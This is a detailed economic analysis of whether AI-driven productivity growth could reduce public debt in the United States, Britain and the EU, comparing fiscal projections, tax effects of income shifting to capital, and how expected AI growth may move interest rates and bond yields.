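The results for shared growth are close to CBO's. In the 2023 edition of CBO's *The Long-Term Budget Outlook Under Alternative Scenarios for the Economy*, an extra half point of productivity growth left debt at 137% of GDP in 2053 instead of 181%. In the 2025 edition, the baseline was 156% in 2055. The same half point lowered that to 113%, according to The Irish Times' *Could AI help America out of its debt hole?* (2025). The investment firm Apollo said at the time that AI could solve the US fiscal problem, which is understandable on those figures because debt would have risen by only 13 points in 30 years.

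CBO did not attribute the extra growth to AI, and its baseline has since worsened. Joint Economic Committee (2026), a letter from the committee's Republican chairman to the House Budget Committee, puts CBO's latest projection for debt in 2055 at 172% of GDP, up 16 points in a year. That increase is about two-fifths of the reduction in the debt ratio that Dynan and colleagues' shared-growth scenario produces over three decades.

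| Scenario | Extra growth per year | Debt without it | Debt with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dynan and colleagues, everyone gains | 0.5 points of TFP | 175% (2056) | 136% |
| Same study, only the top fifth gains | 0.5 points of TFP | 175% (2056) | 126% |
| Same study, only capital owners gain | 1 point of TFP | 175% (2056) | 126% |
| CBO, 2023 edition | 0.5 points of productivity | 181% (2053) | 137% |
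| CBO, 2025 edition | 0.5 points of productivity | 156% (2055) | 113% |
| OBR, spending lags behind GDP | 0.3 points of TFP | 300% (2075-76) | 180% |

*All debt figures are percentages of GDP.*

### Does government spending fall behind the economy?

The British estimate in the table looks the most impressive. The OBR assumed that TFP would grow by 1.3% a year, as it did in the three decades before the financial crisis, instead of 1.0%. Extra investment brings the total gain in productivity growth to about 0.4 percentage points. GDP is almost 17% above the baseline by 2075-76, and debt is lower by 120 percentage points of GDP. Debt still rises, but its steep increase starts nearly 20 years later than in the baseline.

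The OBR held revenue at the same share of GDP as in its baseline and left interest rates unchanged, so almost all of this improvement comes from spending. Public sector pay, the state pension and other welfare payments rise with earnings, and public investment rises with GDP. All other spending is no higher, after inflation, than in the baseline. By the final year, non-interest spending as a share of GDP is about 5 percentage points lower than in the baseline, and the primary deficit is 2.3% of GDP instead of 7.3%.

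The OBR then assumed that non-interest spending would keep its baseline share of GDP, and nearly all the improvement disappeared. The OBR describes the remaining difference only as small, but a rough calculation from its published deficits suggests 25 to 30 points of GDP, all of it because faster growth shrinks the existing debt relative to GDP. The OBR regards the 120-point figure as a likely upper bound.

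In the past, governments have mostly spent the proceeds of growth. British public spending rose from around 10% of GDP at the start of the twentieth century to around 40% now, while the country became several times richer. The total did not shrink even when defence fell from about 8% of GDP after the Second World War to 2.4% by the end of the century. Health and social security grew from about 6% in the 1950s to 19% today. In the United States, Dynan and colleagues found no trend relative to GDP over six decades in revenue, non-defence discretionary spending, or benefits outside Social Security and the major health programmes. Defence spending has shown no trend for three decades.

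Public spending tends to rise with growth for practical reasons, not only because politicians like to spend. If productivity raises wages in private firms, the government has to pay its teachers and nurses more to keep them, even if they teach and treat no more people. Voters also judge public services and pensions by the standards of the society they live in, and a pensioner whose income keeps up only with prices falls behind people at work. Dynan and colleagues doubt that most people would regard this as a continuation of current policy. Median US personal income has risen by more than 50% after inflation over the past half-century, but the public is no keener on tax rises or benefit cuts.

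In its 2023 exercise, CBO estimated how US federal debt would grow if revenue and discretionary spending returned to their 30-year average shares of GDP, without changing its productivity assumptions. On average, discretionary spending was 1.4% of GDP higher than in the baseline, and revenue was 1.2% of GDP lower. Debt passed 250% of GDP by 2053. The baseline to which these studies add AI growth already assumes that discretionary spending will be lower, and revenue higher, than their 30-year average shares of GDP.

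The British record is less discouraging than the OBR's comparison suggests, though. Outside periods of shock, post-war governments have kept spending between about 35% and 45% of GDP. In the OBR's baseline, ageing and health costs push non-interest spending above that range, to 49% by 2075-76, and it stays there in the variant where the gains vanish. If growth were faster and budgets lagged behind it, spending would be about 44%, near the top of the historical range. A government could therefore let spending fall below the baseline without breaking precedent. It would have to refuse increases elsewhere while health and pension costs rose, but British governments did something similar when they cut defence to make room for the welfare state.

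History therefore rules out neither assumption. Full restraint seems unlikely, because public services would have to grow more slowly than private incomes for decades in a country that could afford better. It seems just as unlikely that governments would spend the entire gain while also letting ageing costs rise unchecked. The realistic benefit of half a point of extra growth is probably well below the high figures of 39 points for the United States and 120 for Britain, and above the low figures of 7 and 25 to 30.

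### The first ten years

Extra growth has less time to accumulate over a decade. The only estimate for a large group of countries comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich. Filiz Unsal, its deputy director of economic policy and research, gave the figures for Reuters' *Analysis-AI boom will be no free pass for debt-laden major economies* (2026). The OECD expects its members' debt to rise from about 110% of output to roughly 150% in 2036. If an AI productivity surge also raised employment, the 2036 figure would be 10 percentage points lower, at roughly 140%.

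Private forecasters disagree more widely. Kevin Khang of the asset manager Vanguard told Reuters that AI would most likely lift US growth to an average of 3% through 2040, with debt at around 120% of GDP by the late 2030s. If AI disappoints, he expects 180%. The 60-point gap reflects his pessimism about the bad case more than the benefits of AI, since CBO projects 120% for 2036 without a boom. Kent Smetters, who directs the Penn Wharton Budget Model, expects AI to have a tiny effect on US debt over ten years. He pointed out that Social Security benefits follow average wages and higher private pay also raises the government's labour costs.

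The most favourable ten-year result comes from *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026), which simulates a conventional once-in-a-generation productivity boom, with broad gains and no special disruption. The boom cuts the annual deficit in 2036 by almost 5% of GDP, to around 2%. Fortune (2026) puts the reduction at more than $2 trillion a year and reports that it turns the primary deficit into a surplus. With a deficit that small, the debt ratio would be falling. However, Harris and colleagues estimate that effects specific to AI could cancel more than half of the improvement.

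### How much growth would stabilise the debt?

Asked for a rough estimate, David Miles, a member of the OBR's governing committee, told a House of Lords committee in July 2026 that productivity would probably have to grow by a bit more than 2% a year to hold British debt at just under 100% of GDP (transcript in Lords Economic Affairs Committee, *OBR*, 2026). He mentioned 2.2%, roughly the average from the end of the Second World War to the turn of the century. The OBR's baseline assumes 1.4%, and growth over the past 15 to 20 years has been barely 0.5%. Miles added that "we would have to not spend it all."

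The gap between 1.4% and 2.2% happens to equal the most optimistic estimate the OBR cites for AI, a boost of 0.8 points a year. AI would have to deliver that boost for decades, on top of the gains already in the baseline, while governments held back on spending.

Estimates for the United States are much higher. The Penn Wharton model's 3.5% to 4% and Swagel's 5% to 6% are for GDP growth rather than productivity growth, but this explains only a small part of the difference from Britain. The OBR starts from a planned primary surplus of 1.5% of GDP in 2030-31, while the United States has a primary deficit of 2.6% today. The OBR's calculation also allows half a century for lagging spending to lower the debt, and assumes that interest rates don't change.

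Some widely quoted figures show the growth needed to eliminate the deficit, which is more than is needed to stabilise the debt ratio. The Peter G. Peterson Foundation, for example, cites an estimate by the Fiscal Lab on Capitol Hill, a research group, that real growth of 4.31% a year would eliminate the US deficit by 2035. With debt at 100% of GDP and nominal growth of 4%, a government can run a total deficit of about 3.8% of GDP, including interest, without raising the debt ratio. On the other hand, the Fiscal Lab's estimate uses the budget outlook from before the 2025 tax law, which added to projected deficits. The US economy has grown by an average of 2.5% a year over the past three decades and has never sustained 4.31%.

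The White House's budget, by contrast, assumes real growth of about 3% a year. The Joint Economic Committee, citing the CRFB, reports that this is enough by itself to make debt peak near 103% of GDP in 2029 and fall to about 94% by 2036. But under the debt equation, with 2% inflation and today's average interest rate of 3.4%, a fall of that size also requires the primary deficit to average about 0.3% of GDP, and CBO expects it to be around 2%. Faster growth could close part of that gap, but only if Congress let spending fall well behind GDP within a few years. The committee's chairman, who favours the administration's growth policies, concluded that Congress should not count on growth alone.

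### What if the growth is transformative?

None of these scenarios comes near transformative growth. The largest increase that Dynan and colleagues model is one extra percentage point of TFP growth a year, and no fiscal study appears to have modelled anything like 10% growth. The debt equation can at least show which factors would matter in that case.

Take the illustrative country again, with debt of 100% of GDP, a primary deficit of 2% and an average interest rate of 4%. Real growth jumps to 10% a year immediately and stays there. With 2% inflation, GDP in money terms grows by 12.2% a year. Three versions of this boom differ only in what happens to interest rates and spending:

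| Case | Debt after 10 years | Debt after 20 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No boom: growth and interest both 4% | 120% | 140% |
| Boom, interest rate stays at 4% | 61% | 43% |
| Boom, interest rate climbs to 12.2% over ten years | 90% | 110% |
| Same, with a quarter of non-interest spending frozen in real terms | 71% | 53% |

*Debt as a percentage of GDP. The interest rate is the average on all government debt. In the last case, revenue is 18% of GDP throughout and non-interest spending starts at 20%.*

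If interest rates stay low, the debt problem is over within a decade, even though the government never balances its budget. If the average interest rate on the debt catches up with the growth rate, the debt ratio falls for only about six years, while most of the old low-rate bonds are still outstanding, and then rises again. Once the two rates are equal, the ratio rises by two percentage points a year, as it did before the boom.

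Spending restraint works much faster here than in the ordinary growth scenarios. When the economy grows by 10% a year, a programme with a fixed real budget shrinks by almost half relative to GDP in six years. Freezing a quarter of non-interest spending produces a primary surplus in the sixth year, even if the other three-quarters grows as fast as the economy. A government in that position would find it far easier to stabilise its debt than any government does today, if revenue kept pace with GDP.

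## Why might growth from AI help the budget less than ordinary growth?

If AI produces the growth, revenue may not keep pace with GDP. Most governments tax wages more heavily than profits, and AI could shift income from workers to the owners of machines and software. In the United States, the top federal income tax rate on wages is 37%. Companies pay 21% on their profits, and the top rate on long-term capital gains is 23.8%, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). Much capital is also held in tax-protected retirement accounts and charitable endowments.

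Earlier technologies mostly did not cause this problem in Britain. The *labour share*, the part of national income that goes to workers, has stayed near 55% of GDP since the mid-1980s, while firms adopted computers and the internet. New jobs replaced the ones that disappeared. AI could break this pattern if it takes over tasks faster than new work for people appears.

The OBR has calculated how much revenue the government would lose if a very large share of income moved from wages to profits. In its illustration, wages and salaries fall from 40% of GDP in 2030-31 to 20% in 2075-76, while GDP is the same as in the baseline. The average tax rate is 46% on wages and 27% on profits. (These are higher than the 40% and 17% in the OBR's budget forecast because it defines the taxes and incomes differently here.) Each 1% of GDP that moves from wages to profits therefore reduces revenue by 0.19% of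 GDP, and a shift of 20% of GDP reduces it by nearly 4% of GDP a year.

That would cancel about three-quarters of the benefit from faster growth in the OBR's high-productivity scenario, where the primary deficit in the same year is smaller by 5% of GDP. The OBR did not combine the two scenarios, and it places a halving of the wage share at the upper end of what economists have explored. It estimates that over the next ten years AI could substitute for about 10% of the British workforce and complement the work of another 30%.

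### Baumol's cost disease

Growth can also make public services more expensive. Schools and hospitals have to match rising private-sector pay even if their staff teach and treat no more people, so a lesson or an operation costs more relative to other goods. Economists call this *Baumol's cost disease*, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. A richer country can still afford the services, but they take a growing share of its income unless people accept less of them.

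Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, put the tax problem and the cost disease into one model of the European Union's 27 economies. They start from an identity for the primary deficit:

primary deficit = public services − (labour tax rate × labour share) − (capital tax rate × capital share) − (consumption tax rate × private consumption) − everything else

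Every amount is a share of *value added*, which is output minus the goods and services that firms use up to produce it. Value added is roughly a tenth smaller than GDP. "Everything else" is other taxes minus cash benefits and other spending. In 2023 the EU taxed labour income at an average of 37.0% and capital income at 19.6%, so if the labour share falls by one percentage point, the deficit rises by 0.17 points, unless public services shrink relative to the economy.

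In the model, private firms and public services both produce their output by carrying out many tasks. Machines do 54% of the tasks in the private sector and 22% in public services. AI then raises the private share by 5 percentage points and the public share by 2.5. The 5-point rise is similar in size to the fall in the labour share of companies worldwide between 1975 and 2012. At first, each newly automated task costs 20% less than before. Firms can rent as much capital as they want at a fixed world price, and everyone who loses a task to a machine finds other work. The model doesn't specify how long the change takes, so it could be five years or several decades.

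What happens to the deficit depends on how much the government spends on services:

| EU-27, benchmark case | Services grow with demand | Services stay fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Growth in output | 12% | 14% |
| Growth in public services | 11% | 0% |
| Effect of public spending on the deficit | +0.1 | −2.5 |
| Effect of the lower labour share on the deficit | +0.8 | +0.9 |
| Total change in the deficit | +0.9 | −1.5 |

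*The last three rows are percentage points of value added. The spending row includes the resulting change in consumption tax.*

When public services grow with demand, the deficit rises by nearly 1% of value added even though the economy is 12% larger. That increase is about two-thirds of the rise in age-related spending that the European Commission projects for the EU between 2022 and 2070. Tax receipts increase, but wages rise by only 2.8% while capital income rises by 23%, so most of the new income is lightly taxed. The cost disease adds less than 0.1 points to the deficit, because each unit of public service becomes only 1.5% more expensive.

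If the government provides the same number of school places and hospital treatments as before, the deficit falls by 1.5% of value added while private consumption grows by 17%. Voters would probably not accept that for long. Public services could grow by 7.3% without raising the deficit, about two-thirds of the growth people would want.

Automating schools and hospitals faster does not solve the problem. If public services automate as quickly as private firms, the deficit rises by 0.92 points, compared with 0.83 if they do not automate at all. Each service becomes cheaper, but the economy also grows more, people want more services, and all the additional income goes to capital. AI that makes teachers and doctors more productive without replacing them does lower the deficit.

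### Ownership and benefit rules

Bastani and colleagues find that in all 27 countries the deficit rises if services follow demand and falls if they stay fixed. The increase ranges from 0.4% of value added in Luxembourg to 1.4% in Slovakia, mostly because of differences in taxation. Slovakia's tax rate on labour is 29 percentage points above its rate on capital, while the gap in Luxembourg and the Netherlands is about 7 points. The ranking of individual countries is less certain, since Greece drops from second place to twenty-third if two-thirds of self-employed people's income is counted as labour income instead of capital income.

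The budget outlook is much worse if foreigners own the machines. This is a real possibility for Europe if companies elsewhere own the leading AI systems. If foreign investors finance all the capital that automation adds, residents gain only through higher wages, and the profits go abroad, where European consumption taxes do not reach them. If governments tax capital income where its owner lives, they also lose the tax on those profits, and the deficit rises by 2.9% of value added even if public services stay fixed. If they tax the profits where the machines operate, the deficit rises by 0.8% when services follow demand and 0.2% when services stay fixed.

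Benefit rules could reverse the main result, a 0.9-point rise in the deficit. In the model so far, pensions and other cash benefits, which amount to 17.6% of value added, grow as fast as the economy. If they rise only with prices, they fall by 2.0 points relative to value added, and the deficit would shrink by roughly 1.1 points. If they rise with wages, they fall by 1.5 points, and the deficit would shrink by roughly 0.6 points. Both estimates still have services growing to meet demand.

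Real pension systems often follow prices or wages, at least in part. But the finding that AI widens the deficit applies to a welfare state where services and benefits keep up with the economy while revenue does not. Under those assumptions the deficit is bound to rise, and the model estimates by how much. If benefits instead follow prices or wages, the budget improves because pensioners and benefit claimants fall behind the owners of capital.

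The results also assume that firms can get all the capital they want. When the capital stock cannot grow, as in the short run, wages fall by 9% to 10% and the deficit changes less, either rising by 0.5 points or falling by 0.3 points. The model leaves out unemployment, which would worsen the budget in every case.

### Five offsets in the United States

Harris and colleagues, whose ordinary productivity boom cuts the US deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036, also simulate the effects that might set AI apart from earlier technologies. One of their scenarios disrupts the labour market, another transforms health care, and a third combines both with the ordinary boom. They identify five ways in which AI could cancel part of the gain, and Bove (2026), in *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say*, gives sizes for four of them:

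- **Longer lives.** Better medicine leaves 3 million more people of retirement age in 2036, and they draw pensions and health benefits.
- **Lower participation.** The share of adults in the workforce falls by 3%, leaving about 6 million fewer people at work. They pay less tax, and some claim benefits.
- **Capital income.** Income moves from wages to profits, which the government taxes less.
- **Interest.** Heavy investment in AI pushes up interest rates and adds around $60 billion to the cost of the debt by 2036.
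- **Defence.** An arms race in AI adds more than $350 billion to military spending over ten years.

Longer lives, fewer workers, the shift to capital income, defence spending and interest together cancel between half and two-thirds of the budget improvement from an AI boom, according to Pringle (2026) in *Elon Musk says AI is the only way*. Before these offsets, the boom improves the budget by about $2.2 trillion a year by 2036, so the offsets amount to at least $1.1 trillion. Defence, at an average of $35 billion a year, and interest make up only about a tenth of that, so most of the loss must come from the other three.

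The interest estimate looks low. Even on today's debt of about $30 trillion, an extra $60 billion a year implies that the average rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points, whereas CBO expects interest rates to rise by roughly as much as productivity growth does. The estimate for longer lives is speculative. Bove cites an algorithm for detecting sepsis that hospitals associated with a 17% fall in deaths among patients at risk, but such results are weak evidence of how fast death rates will fall across a whole population.

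After the offsets, the deficit in 2036 would be between 4.4% and 5.2% of GDP. With debt at 100% of GDP and nominal growth of 5%, a deficit of 4.8% keeps the debt ratio steady. So even the reduced gain might roughly stabilise the US debt ratio, if the boom is as large as Harris and colleagues assume. They find that GDP growth affects the deficit far more than any other variable.

### Health care could go either way

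An earlier simulation by two of the same economists found that AI might make the deficit larger. *The fiscal frontier* (Harris, Mehrotra and So, 2024) projected the US budget to 2044 under four scenarios. By the end of the projection, the annual deficit ranges from 1.5% of GDP below the baseline to about 1% of GDP above it.

In the simplest scenario, AI makes people live longer and changes nothing else. Death rates at each age fall by 2% a year instead of the 0.74% that the Social Security trustees expect, which increases the 2044 deficit by 0.9% of GDP. A second scenario adds higher tax revenue and slightly cheaper, less frequent care, and the deficit is smaller by about 1% of GDP.

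The best and worst outcomes come from the other two scenarios, which differ only in how much care patients use. In both, death rates fall by 3% a year, productivity raises tax revenue, and Medicare prices grow more slowly. If use of Medicare grows one percentage point a year more slowly than in the baseline, the deficit shrinks by 1.5% of GDP. If it grows one point faster, the deficit is smaller until 2037 and then larger, because a bigger elderly population also receives more treatment per person.

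In the past, new technology has raised health spending, which supports the less favourable case. Harris and colleagues cite a review of studies that, on average, attributed 35% of the growth in health spending to new technology. A new treatment may cost less per patient but still raise total spending, because doctors can then treat more patients, and illnesses they previously could not treat. AI might differ by letting people manage more of their health at home, but there is little evidence on how much that would reduce spending.

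The 2024 range is less favourable than the 2026 results mainly because its productivity boom is much smaller. Based on the 1990s, that boom adds only about 0.5% of GDP to income and corporate tax revenue, which higher health costs can easily outweigh. The 2026 boom improves the budget by almost 5% of GDP, so the offsets reduce but do not eliminate the gain.

### What job losses would cost

In May 2026, the Budget Lab at Yale tested the effect of job losses, assuming productivity growth of 2.5% a year. Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026) reports that US debt reaches 118% of GDP in 2035 without the AI boom. With the boom and full employment, debt is 100.3% of GDP, about the same as today, and the annual deficit is 3.7% of GDP instead of 6.2%.

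If many people leave the workforce and each receives $5,500 a year, similar to current unemployment benefits, debt reaches about 108% of GDP. If each receives $42,000 a year, the average value of retirement benefits, debt reaches 112%. Raising the payment almost eightfold adds only 4 points, which implies that the smaller payment accounts for less than one point of the increase in debt. The other 7 points or so arise because fewer people work, which lowers output and tax revenue.

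The Budget Lab's figures do not support the headline claim of *AI could solve America's $39 trillion debt crisis* (Angelo 2026) that this would happen only if Washington abandons displaced workers. Debt still rises by about 8 points when the government gives displaced workers very little, and it levels off only if they find new jobs. Generous support raises debt further, but it isn't the main cost.

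The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, expects most displaced workers to find new jobs, as in earlier waves of technological change. ITIF (2026) therefore advises governments not to redesign taxes on the assumption that labour income will shrink. It also built a simple model of how far labour's share of income would have to drop before tax revenue fell.

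The labour share would probably have to fall a long way before taxes on labour and capital raised less money than they do now. At the EU's average tax rates, if output grows by 12%, it would have to fall from 52% to about 34%. In Bastani and colleagues' benchmark it falls by only about 4.5 points. But a government can collect more money and still run a growing deficit if demand for services and benefits rises faster than revenue. ITIF's test therefore shows that the tax base is unlikely to collapse, but not that revenue will keep up with spending.

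### When inequality raises revenue

Some kinds of inequality help the budget because high earners pay higher tax rates. This is why Dynan and colleagues found that US debt falls further when only the top fifth of households gain. Earlier Brookings research cited by Bove found that the 1990s internet boom raised annual US tax revenue by 2.2% of GDP, with capital gains taxes contributing the most. The extra revenue disappeared within a decade.

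John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab included both effects in a July 2026 study. In their rapid-growth scenario, GDP grows by 3.3% a year and AI adds up to $216 billion to federal revenue in 2030, an increase of 3.3%. TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (2026) reproduces their finding that the gain would be about twice as large if labour and capital kept their present shares of income. Even that larger gain would cover only about a fifth of the $2.2 trillion deficit that CBO projects for 2030. Iselin and Nunn add that revenue would rise if inequality among workers grew and fall if it shrank.

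The studies' results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies cover different shifts in income. The average tax rate rises when income shifts from low-paid to highly paid workers, but usually falls when it shifts from wages to profits. In Dynan and colleagues' study, the top fifth receives both salaries and investment income, and the budget gains far less when the same growth goes only to capital owners. Bastani and colleagues' model has only one type of worker, so it cannot capture gains from progressive taxes and probably overstates the loss of revenue if high earners do well.

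Past changes in the labour share suggest a moderate loss of tax revenue. Between 1975 and 2012, the labour share of companies worldwide fell by about 5 percentage points. If the British wage share fell by the same amount, the OBR's tax rates imply a revenue loss of about 1% of GDP a year. That would hurt a government with little room in its budget, but it is far smaller than the loss in the OBR's scenario.

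### Why the estimates differ

| Study | More favourable case | Less favourable case | Main difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bastani and colleagues, EU | Deficit 1.5% of value added lower | 0.9% higher | Whether public services grow with demand |
| Harris and colleagues, 2026, US in 2036 | Deficit almost 5% of GDP lower | About 1.6% lower | Five effects specific to AI |
| Harris and colleagues, 2024, US in 2044 | Deficit 1.5% of GDP lower | About 1% higher | How much health care people use |
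| Budget Lab, May 2026, US in 2035 | Debt 18% of GDP lower | 6% lower | Job losses and support for workers |
| Budget Lab, July 2026, US in 2030 | Revenue about $430 billion higher | $216 billion higher | Whether income shifts to capital |
| OBR, Britain in 2075-76 | Tax revenue unchanged | Nearly 4% of GDP lower | Whether the wage share halves |

*Changes are relative to each study's baseline. The OBR's illustration includes no extra growth from AI.*

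The US studies mostly find that AI still improves the budget after the offsets, while the main European result is a larger deficit. Differences in taxation explain only part of this. Harris and colleagues expect tax revenue to grow roughly in proportion to GDP, so most of their 5-point improvement must come from spending growing more slowly than the economy. Bastani and colleagues also find an improvement, though a smaller one, when they hold public services fixed. They find a larger deficit only when they let the government provide the services a richer population would want.

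## Would interest rates rise before the growth arrives?

In most of these studies, growth and interest rates rise together, but rates could rise years earlier. Lenders set rates based on what they expect, and AI companies need money to build data centres long before the centres earn it back. Tax revenue depends on income people have already received, so a government could pay more interest on its debt for years while it waits for growth.

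### How expected growth raises interest rates

People who expect to be richer in ten years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow. With fewer lenders and more borrowers, the interest rate rises. The *Ramsey rule*, after the mathematician Frank Ramsey, is the simplest version of this idea:

r = ρ + θg

- *r* is the real interest rate on a safe loan over a given period.
- *ρ* (rho) measures impatience, the rate at which people discount the future merely because it comes later.
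- *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person over the same period.
- *θ* (theta) measures how much people want an even standard of living over time. If θ is high, people who expect to be richer want to spend much of the gain early, and it takes a high interest rate to make them save.

Subtracting g from both sides gives r − g = ρ + (θ − 1)g, so the effect of faster growth on the gap depends on whether θ is above or below one. With ρ at 1%, a rise in growth from 2% to 3% has these effects:

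| θ | Interest rate, before and after | r minus g, before and after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2.0% → 2.5% | 0 → −0.5 points |
| 1 | 3.0% → 4.0% | 1 → 1 point |
| 2 | 5.0% → 7.0% | 3 → 4 points |

If θ is 1, the interest rate rises by as much as growth, and the old debt is no easier to outgrow than before. If θ is 2, faster growth makes the old debt harder to outgrow. (The rule gives the rate on new loans, not the average rate on all the debt.)

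The rule also implies that long-term rates can rise before growth does. Suppose θ is 1 and investors learn that growth will stay at 2% for ten years and then run at 3% for the following 20. Average growth over the 30 years is 2.67%, so the rate on a 30-year loan rises immediately from 3% to 3.67%. A government that sells 30-year bonds then pays two-thirds of a percentage point more during a decade in which the economy grows no faster than before. Under this rule, a government that borrowed for one year at a time would pay no more until growth sped up.

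Economists disagree widely about θ. Their models commonly use values between 0.5 and 5, and one estimate based on mortgage choices implies 10. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) compares changes in ten-year real interest rates with changes in professional forecasts of ten-year growth. It uses inflation-linked bonds where they existed and ordinary bonds for a larger group of countries. Its estimates of θ range from 0.2 to 1 and average 0.53. These are correlations, and expected growth explains at most a tenth of the changes in rates.

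On that evidence, CBO's assumption that interest rates rise about as much as productivity growth is at the pessimistic end of the range. In the shared-growth scenario of Dynan and colleagues, US debt in 2056 would be about 130% of GDP instead of 136% if rates rose half as much.

### What if investors expected transformative growth?

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish were mainly interested in a much larger change, transformative AI, which they define as technology that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or causes human extinction. With ρ at 1% and θ at 1, growth of 30% implies a real interest rate of 31%. Fear of extinction would also raise rates, because people who do not expect to be alive have no reason to save. In an earlier online post, the three argued that long-term real rates were then so low that either transformative AI was decades away or markets were badly underestimating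 it.

Long-term real rates still show no sign of explosive growth. In early 2026, according to the OBR, British government bonds maturing between 2040 and 2065 yielded around 2% after inflation. With the same ρ and θ, that yield implies consumption growth of 1% a year. The inference could be wrong, because uncertainty about the future makes people save as a precaution, which lowers rates. Investors could think a boom plausible and still accept a low yield if they also feared ending up poorer.

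A second theory predicts that rates would rise well before the technology arrives. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI eventually takes over all human work, and each household gets a share of the machines' earnings in proportion to the capital it owns at that moment. Households therefore compete to accumulate capital. The model includes ordinary bonds but not government bonds. Because these bonds carry no claim on future AI earnings, they have to pay a much higher interest rate to attract buyers.

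Maresca used two sets of forecasts for when transformative AI would arrive. One-year rates start at about 10% or 16%, depending on the forecast, and 30-year rates at about 12%. Without the race for wealth, one-year rates stay near 3% and only the 30-year rates rise, to between 5.7% and 7.2%, which is the pattern the Ramsey rule predicts.

Maresca did not test the model against market data. In it, households at first save around 80% of national income, which Maresca calls extreme. The model assumes that everyone shares the forecasters' beliefs and that productivity later grows by 30% a year. It is useful mainly for identifying a reason why investors might prefer AI assets to government bonds, not for forecasting the size of the effect.

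### How bond yields react to AI news

Both theories imply that yields should rise when AI advances faster than expected, but US yields have mostly fallen at such times. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tracked yields around the dates of 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was statistically significant only for releases around which users of the forecasting website Metaculus moved their expected date for general AI earlier.

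Under the Ramsey rule, this fall in interest rates would mean that investors expected less growth after each advance. With θ at 2, the average release lowers expected consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year. If the effects accumulated, 30 releases would lower it by 1.5 points, which is hard to believe when CBO has raised its growth forecast. In the same model, rates could also fall because investors see a lower chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or abundance so great that money no longer matters.

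Yields could also fall for other reasons while growth expectations rise. AI may enrich wealthy households, who save much of their income and put some of it into safe bonds. The bond manager PIMCO argues in *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates?* that precautionary saving and better prospects for the public finances could hold rates down for some years even if AI eventually raises growth.

In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, Lustig, Kung and Paron (2026) question whether falling yields mean pessimism about growth. As Andrews and Farboodi summarise the argument, good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and so makes its bonds safer. If that is right, investors are already lending to the United States at lower rates because they expect AI to help pay the debt. If they stopped believing this, yields would rise just as the government learned that the extra revenue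 was not coming.

The pattern may also depend on which models one counts. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, also looked at open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, and found that long-term yields rose after their release. The combined effect of all AI releases on yields may therefore be smaller than the effect of closed-model releases alone.

### AI companies and governments draw on the same savings

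AI can affect interest rates through demand for borrowing as well as through expectations. A country's savings and its borrowing from abroad have to fund both private investment and the government's deficit. When companies and the government both want to borrow more, interest rates rise until households save more or some borrowers give up their plans.

The US government still borrows much more than the large technology companies. In *America's capital crunch*, Basu (2026) puts the federal deficit for the 2026 fiscal year at roughly $2.1 trillion. Nine large technology companies had spent about $600 billion on capital projects over the previous year, less than a third as much. But their spending is growing fast. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that the five largest spent $380 billion in 2025 and that forecasters expected them to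 spend roughly twice that in 2026. Basu also cites $3 trillion in future commitments, mostly for AI, that do not yet appear on the companies' balance sheets.

Until recently the companies paid for nearly all of this from their own cash. Their bond sales are now on course to double in 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects debt to fund more than a third of their AI spending by 2027. Bond sales make the companies' competition with governments for savings more visible, but spending cash on chips also left savers with less to put into government bonds, because the companies could otherwise have kept that money in a bank, lent it or returned it to shareholders.

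Many economists expect this demand to push up the *neutral rate*, the short-term real interest rate once temporary disturbances have passed. *What next for r∗?* (Rachel, 2025) lists AI investment and government borrowing among the forces that could raise it. Reuters reported in 2026 that Barclays and the Institute of International Finance, a bankers' association, had reached similar conclusions about AI.

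Officials at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, are divided. Michael Barr, one of its governors, has modestly raised his estimate of the neutral rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the Fed's chair, calls AI "structurally disinflationary" and thinks an economy able to produce more can have lower interest rates without overheating.

Each could be right about a different kind of AI. *From Servers to Rates*, an IMF paper (Melina and Villa, 2025), presents a model in which investment in computing equipment raises the neutral rate if the equipment complements workers, but calls for looser monetary policy if it replaces them. Governments have most reason to fear the second case because they would lose tax on wages, but lower interest payments might offset part of the loss.

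So far, AI has changed the mix of US investment more than the total. The Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates, investment, productivity, prices, and more* notes that total private investment has been roughly flat as a share of GDP since 2018, while housing's share has been falling. This could mean that AI has added little to the total demand for savings, or equally that high interest rates have already pushed out house builders and made room for data centres. The Minneapolis Fed attributes those rates to the fight against inflation, and adds that data centres are also driving up construction costs.

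Dynan and colleagues point out that an AI boom might attract enough foreign capital to hold US interest rates down. That would leave less capital for other countries, so a country such as Britain could face higher rates without having the AI companies behind the boom.

### Why are yields so high in 2026?

Basu reported that by August 2026 long-term US yields were at their highest since 2007. In late September the ten-year yield passed 5.2%. In Britain, real yields in the first three months of the year were under 0.25% on bonds maturing in 2028, around 1.75% on those maturing in 2040, and about 2% on those maturing later.

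An ordinary bond's yield includes compensation for expected inflation as well as a real return. The conflict in the Middle East has raised energy prices, which can raise yields through inflation without any change in expected growth. The neutral rate excludes inflation, so it is a better place to look for the effects of AI or deficits. Many estimates show that it has risen by about one percentage point in the United States since 2020.

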